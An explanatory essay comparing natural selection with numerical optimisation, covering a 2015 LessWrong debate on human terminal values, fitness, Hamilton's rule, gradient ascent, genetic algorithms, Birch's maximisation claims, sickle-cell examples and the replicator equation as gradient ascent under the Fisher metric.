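# Does Natural Selection Maximise Fitness the Way an Optimiser Maximises a Function? What the Answer Means for Attributing Goals

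## The disagreement and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms leave offspring become more common over generations. Biologists often say that it maximises fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring that a kind of organism leaves. Mathematicians and programmers say that an algorithm maximises a function when it searches for the input that gives the function its largest value. Writers on evolution, psychology and artificial intelligence have moved freely between these two uses of the verb. Some have also concluded that if a process maximises a quantity, then whatever the process produces must have that quantity as its goal. On this reasoning, human beings ultimately aim to copy their genes, and an AI system trained with a reward aims to get the reward.

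In a 2015 argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, participants agreed about most of the biology but disagreed about what humans ultimately value.

### The argument on LessWrong

On 16 February 2015 Phil Goetz published *Uncategories and empty categories*, an essay about concepts whose definitions rule out any instance. His examples included spirits, free will, moral merit and, last on his list, human terminal values. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only for what it leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the distinction with a drive to the supermarket for chocolate. People do not usually make the trip once they know the chocolate is gone, because the drive was only a means of getting it.

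Goetz thought that humans have terminal values, but none that a person would recognise. Human behaviour, he wrote, implements a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes as better or worse) "all of whose terminal values are statements about gene allele frequencies", or how common particular versions of genes are. Hardly anyone had heard of these frequencies until recently, so on this view everything people consciously value, including food and a warm jacket, is instrumental. He defended this in the comments by arguing that what a system optimises depends on what gives it feedback and error-correction, which for humans is reproductive success.

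The question mattered to Goetz for a practical reason, because writers on the forum were discussing "Friendly AI", a proposal for machines that would act on human values after removing human errors. He saw no way to tell the values from the errors except by tracing each value back to a terminal one, and he said that this search ends at the genes.

A commenter defending him wrote that when biologists say natural selection "maximises" fitness, they mean that it slowly replaces things of lower fitness with things of higher fitness, while people who work on numerical optimisation mean something else by the word. The commenter granted that no actual person does the most they can to reproduce, but said fitness still seemed to fit the definition of a terminal value, as something that exists for its own sake. When pressed, the commenter suggested calling fitness "endogenous" to evolution and "exogenous"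 to humans instead, because it is internal to evolution and reaches humans from outside.

A critic replied that evolution cannot have terminal values, because these are "strictly a property of minds" and evolution has no mind. Fitness may well be the criterion for which evolution optimises, but a criterion can operate without anyone wanting it.

The participants disagreed less than it might seem. All of them accepted that selection produced human feelings and preferences, and even the critic accepted that evolution optimises for fitness in some sense. None of them claimed that people try to have as many children as possible. Much of the dispute was over the words "maximise" and "terminal". Goetz counted something as maximising a function if it generally increases the function's value, however slowly and unreliably. When another commenter objected that the products of a maximising process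 need not be maximisers themselves, he agreed and said that he had been using the word loosely. He did not say how much of his thesis about human values would still hold under a stricter definition.

### Genes, selection and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects how the offspring develop or function. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles. Humans carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so a group of 100 people holds 200 copies of such a gene. If 60 of those copies are the same allele, that allele has a frequency of 30 percent. The frequencies of all the alleles of a gene add up to 100 percent, so one can rise only if another falls. *Uncategories and empty categories* also claims, on this basis, that different alleles, and so the people who carry them, play zero-sum games against each other. This claim is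 about frequencies, and an allele's frequency can fall while the number of its copies grows.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the usual conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ from one another, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. *the selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes these conditions as the bare minimum and points out that a wide range of cases meet them. It draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grades cases from paradigmatic to marginal by features such as how faithful the copying is and how smoothly fitness changes with each small genetic change. Computer viruses are a marginal case because, although the most infectious ones survive, they often do not mutate.

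Fitness, or more precisely absolute fitness, is the expected number of surviving offspring, or of gene copies, that a type leaves in the next generation. A fit type need not be healthy or strong. The definition uses the expected number because luck also affects who reproduces. If lightning kills one of two genetically identical animals before it breeds, the two still had the same fitness. Fitness is a property of the type, and one animal's number of offspring is only weak evidence of it.

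Relative fitness is a type's fitness divided by a reference value, usually the fitness of the fittest type or the population's mean fitness. Mean fitness is the average over all members of the population, so common types count for more than rare ones.

Suppose, for example, that a population contains two clonal types, A and B. Clonal organisms reproduce by copying themselves, so every offspring belongs to its parent's type. A has a fitness of 1.2 and B a fitness of 1.5, each type starts with 100 members, and the parents die after reproducing. One generation later there are 120 of A and 150 of B. B's share has risen from 50 percent to 150 out of 270, or 55.6 percent. Mean fitness has risen from 1.35, halfway between the two values, to (120 × 1.2 + 150 × 1.5) ÷ 270, or 1.367. Applying the same rule to later generations gives the following.

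| Generation | Number of A | Number of B | B's share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.350 |
| 1 | 120 | 150 | 55.6% | 1.367 |
| 2 | 144 | 225 | 61.0% | 1.383 |
| 10 | 619 | 5,767 | 90.3% | 1.471 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 332,526 | 98.9% | 1.497 |

This is the slow replacement that the defender on LessWrong had in mind. Members of A have a fitness of 1.2 in every generation and members of B have 1.5, so the mean rises only because B makes up more of the population. It levels off just under 1.5, the fitness of the better type present. A third type with a fitness of 2 might be biologically possible, but the replacement of A by B does nothing to find it.

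Only relative fitness affects how the types' shares change, so B's share rises in the same way whether the population is growing or heading for extinction. Each generation, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by mean fitness. For B that is 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.35, or 55.6 percent again. If the two fitnesses are instead 0.8 and 1.0, the ratio between them is the same. After one generation 80 of A and 100 of B remain, so B's share is still 55.6 percent, although the population has shrunk from 200 to 180.

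The example works out neatly partly because it assumes that each type's fitness stays fixed whatever the proportions of the two types, that there is no sexual reproduction or mutation, and that neither type runs short of food or space.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

An organism can spread its alleles without breeding itself, by helping relatives that carry copies of them to breed. Counting only the organism's own offspring misses this effect, so in 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness. It is an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, usually call it inclusive genetic fitness.

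Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. The relatedness *r* measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's alleles. It is one half for full siblings in a species such as humans.

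In the comments under Goetz's essay, one reader asked how people who take vows of celibacy could be serving their genes. Another answered that they might do so by helping relatives, but that the help would have to be massive: someone who would otherwise have had two children would need to enable a sibling to have four extra. In Hamilton's terms, *r* is ½, *b* is 4 and *c* is 2, so *rb* equals *c*, which is the break-even point. Selection favours the sacrifice only if the sibling has at least five extra children.

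Counting gene copies shows why. If the celibate person carries one copy of a rare allele, each child would have had a one in two chance of inheriting it, so giving up two children loses one expected copy. The sibling has a one in two chance of carrying the allele and would pass it to a given child half the time, so each niece or nephew has a one in four chance of carrying it. Four extra nieces or nephews therefore restore the one expected copy. The same commenter mentioned ants, where full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters, so a sister's three extra offspring would outweigh the loss of two.

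A person's nieces and nephews add to her inclusive fitness only if her siblings would not have had them without her help. Inclusive fitness is a sum of the effects an organism has, so a count of its kin can be a badly misleading guide to it.

Inclusive genetic fitness is also a new concept. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that no one had an explicit idea of it before the twentieth century, and asks why human brains show so little concern with it. Goetz had noted similar ignorance of allele frequencies and concluded that people's conscious values cannot be their terminal ones. Whether such ignorance supports or undermines Goetz's thesis depends on what it takes for a human being to have a goal.

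### Three questions in one sentence

Someone who says that natural selection maximises fitness, and that humans are therefore built to want fitness, takes a position on three separate questions.

1. Does some quantity go up?
2. Does the process aim at that quantity?
3. Does the thing that the process produced pursue it?

Once we specify a quantity, we can determine whether it increases by counting. In the clone example, the candidates include the number of B, B's share of the population and mean fitness. In the shrinking version, B's share and mean fitness rise while the number of B stays at 100. In a population with social behaviour, inclusive fitness is another candidate.

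An increase in some quantity does not show that anything aims to increase it. The critic on LessWrong used the example of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, which increases in the universe as a whole whatever anybody does. The critic suggested that if evolution's products have evolution's criterion as their terminal value, then evolution, which runs on physics, should by the same reasoning have increasing entropy as its own. Goetz thought this absurd and answered that the feedback to the human system occurs at the level of reproduction. Both required more than an upward trend before attributing a goal, but they disagreed about what else was needed.

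A process can also have an aim that its product does not share. A dairy farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk is aiming at milk yield. After many generations the herd gives far more milk, but nobody supposes that the cows are trying to. Conversely, even if the critic is right that evolution has no mind, it does not follow that humans lack fitness as a terminal value, because a mindless process could in principle produce a creature that wanted only copies of its genes.

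The people in the thread were partly answering different questions. The defender's remark about what biologists mean by "maximise" concerns whether something rises. The critic's remark about minds concerns whether the process can want anything. Goetz's thesis is about what humans pursue, and he supported it with a fact about the process that made them. Each question calls for different evidence. Population genetics bears on whether something rises, and an account of what aiming consists in bears on whether the process has a goal. Evidence about what the product pursues comes from examining how the creature behaves and what goes on inside it. The same distinctions apply to a neural network. Its engineers choose the number that training raises or lowers, but they may still not know what the finished system pursues.

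## What it means to maximise a function in numerical optimisation

Numerical optimisation is the study of how to compute the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. People in this field use "maximise" in two ways. A point maximises a function if no other permitted point gives the function a higher value. A procedure maximises a function if it searches for such a point, though most procedures in practical use can miss it.

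### Problems and their solutions

In their lecture slides *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe define an optimisation problem by a variable to choose, an objective function that gives every choice a number, and constraints that rule some choices out. Solving the problem means finding a permitted choice with the highest number, or the lowest if the aim is to minimise. The two tasks are equivalent because minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative.

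Wolfram's *Maximize*, the manual page for a command in the company's mathematical software, gives the example of finding the rectangle with the largest area for a perimeter of 1. The variables are the side lengths *x* and *y*, the objective is the area *xy*, and the constraints are that 2*x* + 2*y* = 1 and that both sides are positive. The answer is a square with sides of ¼. Its area, 1/16, is the maximum, and the pair of side lengths (¼, ¼) is the argmax, the input that gives the maximum.

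This definition involves no process. The square has the largest area whether or not anyone searches for it. Some problems have no argmax, because the constraints exclude every option or the objective can rise without limit. The function −*e*ˣ also has none, because it gets ever closer to 0 as *x* falls but never reaches it.

The person who poses the problem fixes the objective before the search begins. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a division of labour in which the user states what they want and an algorithm then chooses *x*. If the user changes the objective partway through, they have posed a new problem, and changes to *x* that improved the old objective may worsen the new one.

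### Gradient ascent

In *Introduction to "Introduction to Optimization Theory"*, the opening notes of a Stanford course, Sidford (2019) describes most of the course's algorithms as greedy local methods. They get information about the function at the current point, make an improvement and repeat. In gradient ascent, a simple example, each step moves uphill by the gradient multiplied by a step size that the user chooses. The gradient is the function's slope or, with several variables, a vector pointing in the direction in which the function rises fastest.

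The function *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)² has its maximum of 0 at *x* = 3, and its slope at any point is 2(3 − *x*). An optimiser that starts at *x* = 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.1 times the slope at each step. The slope at 0 is 6, so the first move is 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is 4.8, so the second move is 0.48, which brings *x* to 1.08.

| Step | *x* | *f*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −5.76 |
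| 2 | 1.08 | −3.69 |
| 3 | 1.464 | −2.36 |
| 10 | 2.678 | −0.104 |
| 20 | 2.965 | −0.0012 |

Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so *x* approaches 3 without ever quite arriving.

The result depends on the step size. With a step size of 1, *x* jumps from 0 to 6 and back forever, while *f* stays at −9. With a step size of 1.1, *x* goes to 6.6 and then to −1.32, and *f* falls from −9 to −12.96 and then to −18.66. The function, its argmax and the way the procedure uses the slope of *f* are the same in all these runs. A procedure for raising a quantity can therefore lower it if the steps are too large.

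An optimiser can also stop in the wrong place. MathWorks, which makes the technical software MATLAB, gives the example of searching for the lowest value of *x*³ between −2 and 2, starting from ⅓. The program stops almost exactly at 0 and displays a message that it has found a local minimum. The true minimum is at −2, where *x*³ is −8. The curve is so flat near 0 that the program detects no further improvement, although every point to the left of 0 is lower. A point where the slope is zero, called a critical point, may be neither a maximum nor a minimum.

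### Quantities that a process never lowers

With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent never lowers *f*, wherever it starts. A quantity that a process never lowers is called a Lyapunov function of that process, though many textbooks reverse the sign and define it as a quantity that never rises. Such functions help prove that a process settles down. Sidford's notes call similar measures of progress potential functions, and point out that finding a good one can be difficult.

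A process can have many Lyapunov functions. In the example, −(*x* − 3)⁴ also rises at every step until *x* reaches 3, although the procedure never computes it. Gradient ascent on this second function would take different steps, because the function's slope at *x* = 0 is 108 instead of 6. So a quantity that never falls is not necessarily the target.

How gradient ascent chooses its steps identifies its target. It computes each step from the slope of *f*, so if the user replaces the 3 in the formula with a 7, the same procedure heads for 7. A Lyapunov function need not be used to produce the steps, and an observer can work it out afterwards from the path.

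### Local and global maxima

A local maximum is at least as high as the points near it, and a global maximum is at least as high as every permitted point. Another of Wolfram's examples is a curve with a low peak near *x* = 1.36 and a peak more than two million times higher at *x* = 53. Climbing from *x* = 1 leads to the low peak, and from *x* = 50 to the high one. MathWorks' *Local vs. Global Optima* defines an optimum's basin of attraction as the set of starting points that lead to it, and says the company's standard solvers typically find the optimum of the basin they start in.

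Some programs search more widely, such as by starting from many random points. Wolfram's *NMaximize* command always searches for a global maximum, but on many problems it can return a local one. Users of MathWorks' global-search tools cannot be sure they have found a global maximum either, according to the company's *Can You Certify That a Solution Is Global?*

Maximising a function is difficult partly because an algorithm has limited information about it. Suppose an algorithm can check the function's value at any finite number of points between 0 and 1, and finds 0 each time. The function may be 0 everywhere, or it may be 1 at a single point that the algorithm did not check. Sidford uses this kind of argument to prove that no such algorithm can guarantee even a roughly right answer for every function. A limit on how steeply the function can change makes the task possible, because the function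 then cannot rise far between closely and evenly spaced checks. But the number of checks needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, so if one variable needs 10 checks, ten variables need 10 billion.

Convex problems are the main exception. In a convex maximisation problem, such as maximising −(*x* − 3)², neither the function nor the constraints create separate peaks, so any local maximum is also global. Boyd and Vandenberghe write that optimisation problems can "generally" not be solved, though they add that an approximate solution is often good enough. Local methods, which engineers also use to train neural networks, do not show how far the point they find falls below the global maximum.

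### Goetz's defence of the loose sense

The critic on LessWrong had listed things people do that plainly do not maximise reproduction, such as using birth control or browsing the web. Goetz replied that human cognitive algorithms maximise fitness the way any optimisation method maximises a complex function, "unreliably, slowly, not always moving in the right direction". He counted a process as maximising a function if it generally increases the function's value, though he allowed that "optimizes" might be a better word.

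Most optimisation methods stop at whatever local maximum they reach, and some take downhill steps. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a low local maximum. When a dataset is very large, programmers often estimate the slope from a small random sample of it, and a step based on a poor estimate can lower the objective. If engineers can say that these methods maximise a function, slowness and occasional reversals are not enough to rule out saying the same of natural selection.

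The "generally increases" test is too easy to pass. In the gradient ascent from 0 to 3, *x* and *x*² also rise at every step, so by Goetz's rule the procedure maximises both. Yet if it starts from 5, both fall while *f* still rises. The rule also leaves out what makes a method unreliable. An engineer can say that a solver failed on *x*³ because the objective was set beforehand and −2 does better on it than 0. If the only evidence for the objective is that it tends to go up, only a decrease counts as a failure.

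Genetic algorithms, which are programs modelled on evolution, show that scores can trend upward without being optimised. Such a program starts with a random population of strings of digits and scores each one. It copies strings in proportion to their scores, alters and recombines some of the copies at random, and repeats the process. In *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, De Jong ran one with *x*² as the score, for values of *x* between 0 and 4. The population soon clustered towards 4 and its average score rose. After 500 generations it was still a mixture of strings, because random changes kept producing new ones as fast as selection removed them.

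De Jong points out that in such a program the best string may never appear, or may appear and then vanish within a generation or two. Selection also weakens as the scores converge. If most of the population scores between 99 and 100, a string that scores 100 gets only about 0.012 percent more copies than one that scores 99.988. Programmers who want an optimiser therefore modify the algorithm to keep a record of the best string so far, protect that string from replacement, or allot copies by rank instead of score. De Jong prefers to describe the unmodified algorithm as a way of getting a high total payoff from a limited number of trials, an interpretation he takes from John Holland's original work on genetic algorithms.

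By Goetz's rule, the unmodified algorithm maximises the score, since the average generally goes up. But engineers usually compare optimisers by the best value each one finds, and the algorithm may do badly by that standard. Goetz's rule can show that a population scores better than it used to, but not that it is near the best possible score.

His reply was also about people's minds, not the process that produced them. He conceded elsewhere in the thread that the two can differ. Gradient ascent, for example, is a search process, but its output is only a number, such as 2.965.

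### Two adjustments with no common maximand

Some numerical procedures do not, as a whole, maximise any single quantity. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples from machine learning. The best known is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Each network has its own objective, and a change that improves one objective often worsens the other.

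The same difficulty arises in a much smaller case, where one rule adjusts *x* to raise the product *xy* while another adjusts *y* to lower it. The slope of *xy* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. With a step size of 0.1, each step therefore adds 0.1*y* to *x* and subtracts 0.1*x* from *y*. Starting from (1, 0), the point moves to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), then to (0.97, −0.299). While *x* is positive, *y* keeps falling. Once *y* is negative, *x* falls too, and when *x* drops below zero, *y* starts to rise. The point goes round the origin about once every 63 steps, and *xy* swings between negative and positive values.

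Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what happens to the distance from the origin. If the step size is η and both rules act at the same time, the squared distance after one step is

(*x* + η*y*)² + (*y* − η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²)

With η = 0.1 it grows by 1 percent at every step, so the point spirals outward. If the rules are applied in turn, so that the second uses the new value of *x*, the distance stays bounded but the point still never settles. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that the same bound holds in a wider class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With infinitely small steps, the path is an exact circle.

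No function can rise all the way round a circle, because it would have to end higher than it began at the same point. Letcher and colleagues use a more general test, which compares how each variable's adjustment changes with the other variable. The adjustment to *x* is *y*, which rises by 1 when *y* rises by 1, and the adjustment to *y* is −*x*, which falls by 1 when *x* rises by 1. The two adjustments can't be slopes of one function, because these rates of change, 1 and −1, are not equal. If both rules raised *xy*, both rates would be 1 and the common function would be *xy*. Game theorists call a game with matching rates a potential game. Its separate adjustments amount to climbing one function, even if nobody wrote that function down.

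The outward spiral also has a Lyapunov function, *x*² + *y*², which rises at every step. An observer who saw only the path might conclude that the system maximises its distance from the origin, but neither rule uses that distance. If the rules take turns, the distance stops growing steadily, even though each rule's objective is unchanged.

It is also hard to say what would count as progress without a common objective. Letcher and colleagues note that the objectives of two adversarial networks are poor guides to the quality of the images. The problem can also arise with a single learner. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that a common way of using rewards to adjust a system need not follow the gradient of any function.

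### A checklist for natural selection

Gradient ascent on −(*x* − 3)² with a step size of 0.1 meets five conditions, but natural selection may meet only some of them.

1. **The function is fixed.** The value of *f* at a given *x* is the same at step 20 as at step 1. If the target instead moved so as always to be three units ahead of *x*, the procedure would keep moving without getting any closer.

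2. **Values are comparable over time.** A value of −0.1 is better than −9 whenever it occurs. Some genetic algorithms rescale the scores in each generation to keep selection strong, so a rescaled score of 1.2 in generation 5 may represent a worse string than the same score in generation 50.

3. **The steps raise the function.** Occasional falls are compatible with this, as Goetz said, but the steps must raise the function in general, and the function must be one that somebody can name without first looking at which way things went.

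4. **Stopping points are maxima.** A local maximum is enough, since most software offers no more. A flat place on a slope, like the one at 0 on *x*³, is not enough, and neither is a balance between selection and random change.

5. **The objective is specified apart from the thing adjusted.** In a genetic algorithm, as *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* explains, the fitness function comes from outside, and a programmer can attach the same machinery to any suitable problem. In the biological case that the program imitates, fitness summarises how many births and deaths occurred.

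The fifth condition matters because a scientist can also use an objective purely to describe behaviour. Boyd and Vandenberghe list "an organism acts to maximize its reproductive success" among models that are very crude and yet often work very well. The modeller chooses the objective in such a model, and a good prediction does not show that anything in the organism computes that objective.

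## When natural selection raises average fitness

Biologists use "maximises" for several different claims, though Goetz's defender on LessWrong took them to mean slow replacement. *Fitness maximization*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, distinguishes four. Each is about either a population's mean fitness or the fitness of individual organisms, and about either where the population settles or the direction in which it changes.

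| | Where the population settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean fitness** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if any change in allele frequencies would lower its mean fitness | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably changes allele frequencies in a way that raises mean fitness |
| **Individual fitness** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that give it the highest fitness, or inclusive fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards the state in which every organism has those traits |

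A stable equilibrium is a set of allele frequencies that selection leaves unchanged, and to which the population returns after a small disturbance.

Birch argues that none of these claims entails another. MAX-B would be true and MAX-A false if selection raised mean fitness whenever a population was changing but let it come to rest below a peak. Or populations might rest only at peaks, though selection did not reliably move them there. The claims about mean fitness can also be true when the claims about individuals are false, because a population can have the highest mean fitness possible for it while many of its members have inferior traits.

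In numerical optimisation, "maximise" can describe a point or a procedure. MAX-A roughly matches the first use and MAX-B the second, though some theorists would not apply the word to MAX-B. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) credits the population geneticist Warren Ewens with the objection that a tendency for fitness to increase does not imply that fitness is at a maximum when the increase stops.

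Researchers who study animal behaviour rely mainly on the claims about individuals. Population geneticists have mostly studied mean fitness, and the claims about mean fitness hold best in a model with a single gene.

### One gene with constant fitnesses

Suppose that a gene has two alleles, A and S, and that *p* is the frequency of S. If people choose mates without regard to this gene, a fraction (1 − *p*)² of newborns have two copies of A, a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy of each, and a fraction *p*² have two copies of S. These combinations, AA, AS and SS, are the genotypes. If each has a constant fitness, mean fitness is

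*w̄* = (1 − *p*)² *w*(AA) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) *w*(AS) + *p*² *w*(SS)

A copy of S has another S as its partner with probability *p*, and an A with probability 1 − *p*. The average fitness of S copies is therefore *p* *w*(SS) + (1 − *p*) *w*(AS), and that of A copies is *p* *w*(AS) + (1 − *p*) *w*(AA). As with clones, an allele's new share is its old share multiplied by its average fitness and divided by the mean fitness *w̄*, so the change in *p* over one generation is *p*(1 − *p*) times the S average minus the A average, all divided by *w̄*.

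The slope of mean fitness, which is the rate at which *w̄* changes as *p* changes, turns out to be exactly twice that difference. Substituting it gives an equation that the American geneticist Sewall Wright discovered:

Δ*p* = [*p*(1 − *p*) / 2*w̄*] × d*w̄*/d*p*

The part in square brackets is positive whenever both alleles are present. So S becomes more common if an increase in its frequency would raise mean fitness, and less common if an increase would lower mean fitness. As Birch reports, mathematicians proved in 1959 that mean fitness reliably increases in models of this kind and that the stable equilibria are the maxima of mean fitness. The proofs assume a single gene, random mating, genotypes that differ only in survival, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each genotype is.

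In this model, selection meets four of the five conditions that gradient ascent met. The function stays fixed, its values are comparable over time, the steps raise it, and the stable stopping points are maxima. Selection does not meet the fifth condition, that someone or something specifies the objective separately from what is adjusted. Nothing in the population computes mean fitness or its slope. People with some genotypes die more often than others, and it follows algebraically that the frequencies move toward higher mean fitness.

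### Sickle-cell anaemia

The S allele of the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is a standard example. People with two copies of S have sickle-cell anaemia, a serious disease. People with one copy of S and one of the usual allele, A, have some protection against malaria that people with two copies of A lack. In a region with a lot of malaria, illustrative fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. If *p* is the frequency of S, mean fitness is 0.9 + 0.2*p* − 0.9*p*². Its slope is 0.2 − 1.8*p*, so mean fitness peaks at about 0.911 when *p* is 1/9 (about 0.111).

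If S starts at a frequency of 50 percent, Wright's equation gives the following.

| Generation | Frequency of S | Mean fitness | Newborns with the best genotype, AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.775 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.843 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.873 | 43.3% |
| 5 | 21.6% | 0.901 | 33.8% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 0.909 | 26.5% |
| Eventually | 11.1% | 0.911 | 19.8% |

Mean fitness rises in every generation and levels off at its peak, as MAX-A and MAX-B require. But the share of newborns with the best genotype falls from half to about a fifth. MAX-C and MAX-D are false here, at least for changes on this timescale.

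The two results are compatible because AS people do not breed true. On average, half of the children of two AS parents are AS, a quarter are AA and a quarter are SS. A generation of only AS people would have a mean fitness of 1, but their children would have a mean of 0.775, the figure in the top row. In optimisation terms, random mating is a constraint, and the peak of 0.911 is the highest mean fitness a population can have if its genotypes are always in the proportions that random mating produces.

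Estimates of the real fitnesses vary, but their order is the same. The Biology Project's *Population Genetics* (2006), a set of exercises from the University of Arizona, gives 0.76, 1 and 0.20, based on research from the 1950s. Those values put the peak at 23 percent S. Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, used data from Burkina Faso and an assumed malaria mortality of 10 percent to estimate 0.86, 0.98 and 0.11. Those values put the peak at 12 percent.

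Hedrick measures fitness relative to a still fitter genotype, CC, which has two copies of a third allele. CC people have strong protection against malaria and do not get sickle-cell anaemia. Their fitness on this scale is 1, while the mean fitness of a population at the equilibrium between A and S is about 0.87. So the peak in mean fitness for A and S is not the highest once C is available.

Whether selection can move the population from the lower peak to the higher one depends on the fitness of people with a single copy of C, because a person rarely inherits two copies of a rare allele. *Lecture 10*, from an online course in population genetics, treats AC people as susceptible to malaria. In that case C stays rare, and the population remains at the lower peak. Hedrick estimates that AC people have some protection, with a fitness of 0.94. Rare copies of C then have a slightly higher average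 fitness than the population as a whole, and he calculates that C would replace both other alleles in about 5,000 years. If he is right, the equilibrium between A and S is a maximum only while C is absent.

### The adaptive landscape

In 1932 Wright proposed picturing such models as a landscape. In the version that textbooks now use, each location is a set of allele frequencies and the height is mean fitness. The population is a single point that climbs as selection changes the frequencies. Birch points out in a footnote that Wright first imagined a landscape in which each location was a genotype, next to the genotypes that differ from it by one gene, and the population was a cloud of such locations. MAX-A and MAX-B can be pictured only in the textbook version, because the original did not use mean fitness as its height.

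The fitness landscape for sickle-cell anaemia, with only the A and S alleles present, has one peak. A landscape has two peaks if people with one copy of each allele have the lowest fitness. Suppose fitness is 1 for people with two copies of one allele, 0.9 for those with two copies of the other, and 0.8 for those with one of each. Mean fitness is lowest, at 0.867, when the first allele has a frequency of one third. If the first allele starts above that frequency, it takes over and mean fitness rises to 1, but if it starts below, the second allele takes over and mean fitness rises only to 0.9. Like a local optimisation method, selection can therefore end at the lower peak, depending on where it starts.

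Wright thought that a population could sometimes escape from a low peak, but not by selection alone. In a small population, chance strongly affects which alleles parents pass on. The resulting random changes, known as genetic drift, can carry the population downhill and across a valley, much as simulated annealing relies on downhill steps. In Wright's shifting balance theory, selection then takes the population up a higher peak, and its members migrate and spread their alleles more widely. *Lecture 10* mentions a 1997 critique by Coyne, Barton and Turelli, who found very little evidence that this last stage happens in nature.

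### Selection as gradient ascent

Wright's equation resembles gradient ascent, but its step size varies because it includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the allele's current frequency. For the same slope and mean fitness, the frequency of an allele at 50 percent changes about 25 times as fast as that of one at 1 percent. The source of this factor is easier to see if we return to clones and allow any number of types.

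Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, treats time as continuous, so that fitness becomes a growth rate per head. If *pᵢ* is the share of type *i*, *fᵢ* is its fitness and *f̄* is mean fitness, it follows that

d*pᵢ*/d*t* = *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

This is the replicator equation. Types with above-average fitness increase their share, and they do so in proportion to how common they already are.

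Gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises a function most for a given distance, so it depends on how one measures distance. The usual method for a small change is to square the change in each share and add up the squares. The Fisher metric, which evolutionary theorists also call the Shahshahani metric, divides each square by the current share before adding:

length² = Σ (change in *pᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*

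This makes changes in rare types count for more. If there are two types, a rise in one type's frequency from 1 to 1.1 percent is about five times as long as a rise from 50 to 50.1 percent.

If each type's fitness is constant, a set of small changes *vᵢ* in the types' shares raises mean fitness by Σ *fᵢvᵢ*. The changes must add up to zero because the shares must add up to 1. Among all such changes of a given length on this measure, the ones that raise mean fitness most are proportional to *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*), which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. With constant fitnesses, selection among clones is therefore gradient ascent on mean fitness under the Fisher metric. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) derives the replicator equation as a gradient flow in the same way.

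The one-gene equation has the same form. With two alleles, the squared length of a change in *p* is the change squared, then divided by *p*(1 − *p*), so gradient ascent under this metric multiplies the ordinary slope by *p*(1 − *p*). The remaining multiplier, 1/(2*w̄*), is the step size.

Baez also proves that the squared speed at which the population changes, as measured by the Fisher metric, always equals the variance in fitness. The variance is the average squared distance of individuals' fitness from the mean, so it is zero if all individuals have the same fitness. When each type's fitness is constant, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to this variance.

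The result about speed holds even if each type's fitness depends on the numbers of all the others, but mean fitness may not rise in that case. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change, though not necessarily progress. He also points out that the result applies to almost any set of equations for how several positive quantities change, even if the quantities have nothing to do with reproduction. Dividing each quantity's rate of change by the quantity itself gives a number that can be treated as its fitness.

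### Why this is not ordinary steepest ascent

With two types, the population can move only up or down, so the Fisher metric affects only how fast it climbs. With three or more, the metric also affects the direction. Suppose there are three clonal types and the fittest is rare. The last column of the table shows the direction of steepest ascent under ordinary straight-line distance, with a step as long, by that measure, as the step selection takes.

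| Type | Fitness | Current share | Change under selection | Change under ordinary steepest ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | −4.9 points | −3.4 points |
| 2 | 1.2 | 49% | +4.1 points | −1.7 points |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1% | +0.8 points | +5.1 points |

In this generation selection mostly replaces type 1 with type 2, although type 3 is far fitter than either. Ordinary steepest ascent would reduce types 1 and 2 and increase only type 3, raising mean fitness by 0.048, about three times the 0.016 that selection achieves. Type 3 eventually takes over because its share grows fastest in proportion to its size. If type 3 were absent, selection would keep its share at zero, while the ordinary gradient would still point towards it.

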